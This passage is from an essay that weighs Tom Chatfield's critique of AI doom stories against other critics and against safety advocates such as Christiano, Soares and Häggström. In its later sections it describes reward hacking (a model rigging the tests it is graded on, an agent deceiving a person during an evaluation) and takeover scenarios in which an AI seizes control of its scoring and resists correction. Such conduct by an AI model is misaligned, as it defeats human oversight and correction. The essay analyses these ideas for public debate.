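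Chatfield has a stake in this as an author and a former chair of ALCS, though ALCS has a bigger one. Most of its income comes from licences that the Copyright Licensing Agency sells, according to ALCS's *September 2026 distribution* (2026), and an AI licence would be one more. Individual writers usually receive modest sums. In that payment round, 60.6% of the members paid received between £10 and £100.

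AI companies have interests in this debate too. Meta paid for Biga's (2026) policy brief, *The Battle for Data*, which argues that every rule on training data is a trade-off, because easier access for AI companies means less direct benefit for the owners. Biga warns that restrictive countries may end up without AI that understands their own language and culture, and he favours the European Union's system, in which companies may use a work unless its owner opts out. ALCS replies that opting out leaves authors to police uses they can't see. Even sympathetic lawyers doubt that voluntary licences will be enough. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* calls them a useful but insufficient complement to other measures, and reports that they remain rare in the EU.

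The British government said in March 2026 that it no longer preferred an opt-out system, but it has yet to decide what to do instead. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter dated 13 October, the MP Caroline Dinenage complained that it still hadn't announced an alternative and asked which minister was responsible. She had already said, in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), that the country had made no progress in two years.

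This is the kind of progress Chatfield recommends, with a definite proposal, a price, and people on both sides who have to defend their positions. It also bears on his complaints about corporate interests and about distraction by the apocalypse. Dinenage's letter points to delay and confused responsibilities, and doesn't mention extinction risk. The novelist Joanne Harris, commenting on the ALCS survey, blames technology companies that lobby for exceptions to copyright. In this case, corporate interests explain the neglect of a present wrong better than distraction does.

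### When nobody can repair the damage

Much of Chatfield's alternative relies on repairing harm after it happens. For example, a company that trained its AI on a novel without permission can still pay the novelist, and 92% of the writers in the ALCS survey wanted compensation for past use. Chatfield likes the French philosopher Paul Virilio's remark that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. He wants developers to learn from such failures, but that works only if someone survives them to apply the lessons.

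Some of his ideas do apply before a disaster. He wants ethical codes to address whether a system should exist at all, and in his 2023 speech he calls for action before bad habits become "entrenched in code itself". In his interview with Flyn, he praises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for arguing that AI systems should be uncertain about their goals and willing to let people switch them off. Developers must build an off switch before they need it, so recommending one means planning for a failure that hasn't happened.

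In the same interview, though, Chatfield warns against "focusing on imaginary problems" and asks people to put theories to scientific tests. Researchers can test parts of the danger in a laboratory, such as whether a model resists being switched off, but they can't test extinction itself and then correct the mistake. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to stop a project, and Chatfield doesn't say how.

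The title *Big bang, low bar* suggests that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Chatfield could adopt this rule without believing in the singularity. The rule doesn't specify how unlikely a disaster has to be, but people could argue about that in the way he recommends, weighing the harms of delay against the interests of the people of 2060, with somebody speaking for them.

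## How his view compares with other critics and with safety advocates

Several critics make complaints like Chatfield's, and most of them argue more forcefully than he does. They were most active in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and posted that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10%.

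The reply closest to Chatfield's is the columnist Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). She objects to presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption because this draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Sasha Mudd describes much the same two futures in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* but calls them incompatible, whereas Chatfield makes the odder claim that they share a plot.

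### Philip Ball and the industry's story

Philip Ball makes a fuller case against the industry in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026). He is dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. In his account, technology companies have spent years cultivating an image of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Politicians and reporters have few means of questioning technical claims, and everyone has grown up with stories about intelligent machines. He says these conditions, along with the belief that technical advance is practically a law of nature, let the companies set the terms of the debate. Ball calls this "narrative capture", and he thinks the right response is to challenge the framing rather than offer a different probability. He had already argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying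 distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

Ball thinks the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, and someone who spends years among colleagues who expect to build a superintelligence could misjudge the odds in good faith. Richard Seymour is less charitable in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he interprets the warnings as a bid for money, since a machine that could destroy everyone sounds worth an enormous investment.

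Chatfield agrees with much of Ball's argument. He too thinks companies profit when their plans look inevitable, and on *The Examined Life* he says that people who discuss the singularity believe they are "dealing in objective facts" when their talk is full of unstated assumptions about plot. But he traces the story to a fear much older than any company, and doesn't say that the industry imposed it. He also doesn't share the confidence expressed in Ball's title, since he allows that the story may be partly true.

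Ball's own history supports Chatfield's account of where the story came from. He points out that Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking gave these warnings years ago, and neither was selling chatbots. Ball could answer that the industry exploited the fear without inventing it, which is easier to defend than the claim in his subtitle.

Dejan Grba is the harshest of these critics. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he accuses existential risk researchers and effective altruists of presenting the technology industry's worldview as scholarship. Chatfield is much kinder about effective altruists, but both men think that engineers who hope to align AI with "human values" tend to forget how much humans disagree.

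### Shannon Vallor and "superhuman" machines

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, uses the word when he warns lawmakers that people may lose control of AI. In September 2023 Vallor asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman just by solving problems faster. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argues that the word hides most of what people care about in being human. She also argues that anyone who accepts speed and accuracy as the measure of a person will find it easier to give up human judgment to a machine. She thinks this happens whether the speaker is celebrating AI or afraid of it.

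Chatfield comes close to this on *The Examined Life*, where he calls a machine "a very poor analogy for a life or a mind". He warns that people who draw enough diagrams of users clicking and engaging end up believing that we are just algorithms. He prefers the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's description of humans as "dependent rational animals", who arrive helpless and need one another throughout their lives. But his argument depends less than Vallor's on what machines lack. Unlike Chatfield, she would have to revise part of her argument if somebody built a conscious machine, because she says that an AI tool is "dark inside".

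Vallor accepts that powerful, unreliable AI in weapons or infrastructure is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Steven Pinker (2026) also separates AI safety from AI doom. Safety advocates could even use Vallor's premise, because they fear a system that is very good at getting results but has no moral intelligence.

### What the safety advocates claim

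Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the president and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the starkest view. The page for a March interview with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), summarises their book as saying that continuing on our present path will almost certainly end our species.

Paul Christiano is less certain but expects trouble sooner. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026, he told an audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Paul Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and someone who tried to stop them would do no better than one person against the US military.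 Christiano distinguishes this from extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if nobody did, he says, people would lose the power to govern themselves.

His explanation starts with training. People, or programs standing in for them, score what a model does, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that the model therefore learns to get high scores, which is not quite the same as learning to help. The two usually coincide, but they differ wherever a model can fool the grader. For example, a model asked to fix a faulty program can repair the fault or rig the test that detects it, and a grader who sees only the test result will give both full marks.

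OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case in December 2016. An agent playing a boat-racing game could score by circling and hitting the same targets, so it never finished the race. Today's models are more capable. Christiano told his Toronto audience about a recent safety evaluation in which an AI agent deceived a person who stood in the way of its task.

Christiano expects better graders to keep helping for the next few generations of models, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). But a grader has to recognise bad work, and the model may eventually understand the work better than the grader does. A system that aims at high scores would then have a reason to seize control of the scoring and to stop anyone from correcting it. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

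### Is it a myth or a forecast?

In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik J. Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), discusses Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which consumes the world, people included, to make more of them. Larson thinks such thought experiments reveal our own intuitions and fears, and he doubts that they tell us much about machines. This adds to Chatfield's critique, which says that the singularity expresses a fear but doesn't examine the thought experiments behind it.

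Larson's other examples make his case harder to defend, though. He recalls Einstein at 16 imagining himself running alongside a beam of light, and Newton wondering whether the force that pulls down an apple also holds the Moon in orbit. These were also intuitions, but they became physics when somebody worked out consequences that observers could check.

Soares and Yudkowsky do sometimes argue like mythmakers. The Spectator Australia describes their parables about an ape god, alien birds and the Aztecs, in which sceptics scoff at a wiser character and then die horribly. But there is an argument beneath the parables, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lays out its premises:

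- It is possible to build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world.
- People could build it in the not too distant future.
- Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put those first.

Häggström supports the premise about goals with two ideas. The first is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a machine will not become kind just by becoming clever. The second is that, whatever a system's goal is, the system is more likely to reach it by staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. Grba sees no reason why software that optimises a fixed goal would aim to dominate. On Häggström's account, it wouldn't have to, because control would be a means to its existing goal, as money is for people who want different things.

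Researchers can gather evidence on much of this by measuring how fast models improve and whether more capable models cheat their graders more or less often. If cheating became rarer as models improved, even where the models had no reason to expect detection, Christiano's mechanism would look much weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have given nearly the same account in 2016, apart from the timing. That means he could have described the problem before today's chatbots existed, and models have since learned to game their grading, although a sceptic could still take the unchanging account as a sign of a myth.

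Christiano's dates allow a rougher test. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. Suppose a sceptic gives it 2%. If superintelligence arrives, Christiano will have given that outcome about 17 times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome only about 1.5 times the probability Christiano did (98% against 67%). A year without a takeover would be even weaker evidence for the sceptic, because Christiano puts that risk at only about 10%. If companies do slow down, the forecast can't be tested this way.

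This is a causal forecast, but some of its supporters tell it as a myth, and nobody can test its last step, extinction, in advance.

### Is it determinist?

Chatfield's criticism of determinism mostly doesn't apply to Soares and Yudkowsky. As the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows, they predict what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, not that somebody will. Suppose such a system, once built, would have a 95% chance of killing everyone. If there is a 90% chance that someone builds it, the overall risk is about 86% (0.9 × 0.95). If governments cut the chance of building it to 10%, the risk falls to 9.5%.

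The Spectator reports that the two men propose an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. In his review, *if anyone builds it everyone dies*, Euan Lawson, the editor of a British medical journal, summarises their message as doom "unless we do something about it". The Spectator article also supposes that technology bosses tell themselves that if they don't build superintelligence, someone else will. That belief is much closer to the determinism Chatfield describes than the two men's position is, and their treaty is a response to it.

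Christiano's estimates also depend on what people do, whereas a determinist would have no reason to give different numbers for different policies. He puts the risk of a takeover over the next year at around 10%, and "significantly more" if developers race ahead without precautions. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks a takeover within three years is roughly 50% likely.

Chatfield has a better case about what happens after somebody builds the machine. In Soares and Yudkowsky's account, people can choose what happens until that moment but not afterwards, which is very like the "historical no return" he objects to. He also worries about a final judgment that overrides ordinary ethics, and there is a real example of this. Soares told The Spectator that if diplomacy failed, states should be prepared to bomb data centres as a last resort, even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons,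 "because otherwise you die". Soares may be right if extinction is the alternative, but if the chance of extinction is a few per cent, a strike that could start a nuclear war might be the greater danger. Chatfield's complaint about overconfidence matters a great deal here because the case for a strike depends on how likely extinction is.

### Do commercial interests explain it?

Philip Ball says that the line between those who promote AI and those who fear it is less clear than it looks, and some facts support him. According to the journalist James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky had a part in introducing the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder. That means Yudkowsky helped to start the AI race, though he is one of the people most frightened by it. Jacobin adds that talk of extinction hasn't hurt business.

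But many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about its dangers. Häggström is an academic, and in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) he treats Christiano's warning as credible and urgent. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, David Futrelle (2026) tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation, which would be an unlikely way to advertise AI. Ball could reply that these people have absorbed a story the industry spread, and Häggström does lean on Christiano's authority. That may be true of some of them, but if Ball said it of everyone, no warning could count against his theory.

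The timing also fits poorly with the theory that companies need fear of extinction to sell their products. According to the page for Soares's interview, people had largely stopped talking about extinction by March 2026, even as they took up AI for work, school and birthday parties.

Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, but he wants a pause that would cost the company a great deal. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks this would take months, possibly six to twelve. He was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view.

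A pause of that kind would be better evidence of the companies' motives than anything their executives say, because it would lose them money. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, though he didn't say who there supports one. If the companies refused to pause but kept talking about extinction, Seymour's account would look stronger, but they might also refuse because they fear being overtaken by rivals.

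Ball's theory is better at explaining why newspapers treat a junior researcher's resignation as a revelation than at explaining why people believe in the danger. Even a complete account of who profits would not make Häggström's premises any stronger or weaker.

### Common ground

Christiano's account of training is a good argument against the idea that technology is neutral. Engineers decide what to score, which shapes how the system behaves before any customer uses it. Chatfield could add training to his examples of values built into tools.

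Neither side thinks the future is fixed. Chatfield points to the labour laws that brought factories under control, Soares wants a treaty, and Christiano hopes governments will slow AI development sharply. They all care about people who will be alive decades from now. Häggström still accepts the longtermist case for AI safety, but he has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public debate because he thinks AI could kill us and our families within years.

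Häggström also argues that people who study AI's present harms and people who fear a takeover are natural allies against those who want companies to develop AI quickly and without restrictions. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who pointed out that nobody can have less racist or safer AI until companies know how to control their systems. Chatfield is glad that somebody worries about superintelligence, so he could join that alliance more easily than Ball or Grba.

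Chatfield would still disagree with its other members about timing. He expects people to build a technology first and correct it together afterwards. Christiano's plan for alignment is partly similar, since he hopes that AI systems will help to solve the problem as they improve. Patel titles that part of their conversation with a phrase about building the plane while flying it. But Christiano doesn't trust the plan enough to rely on it yet, so he is asking for a pause.
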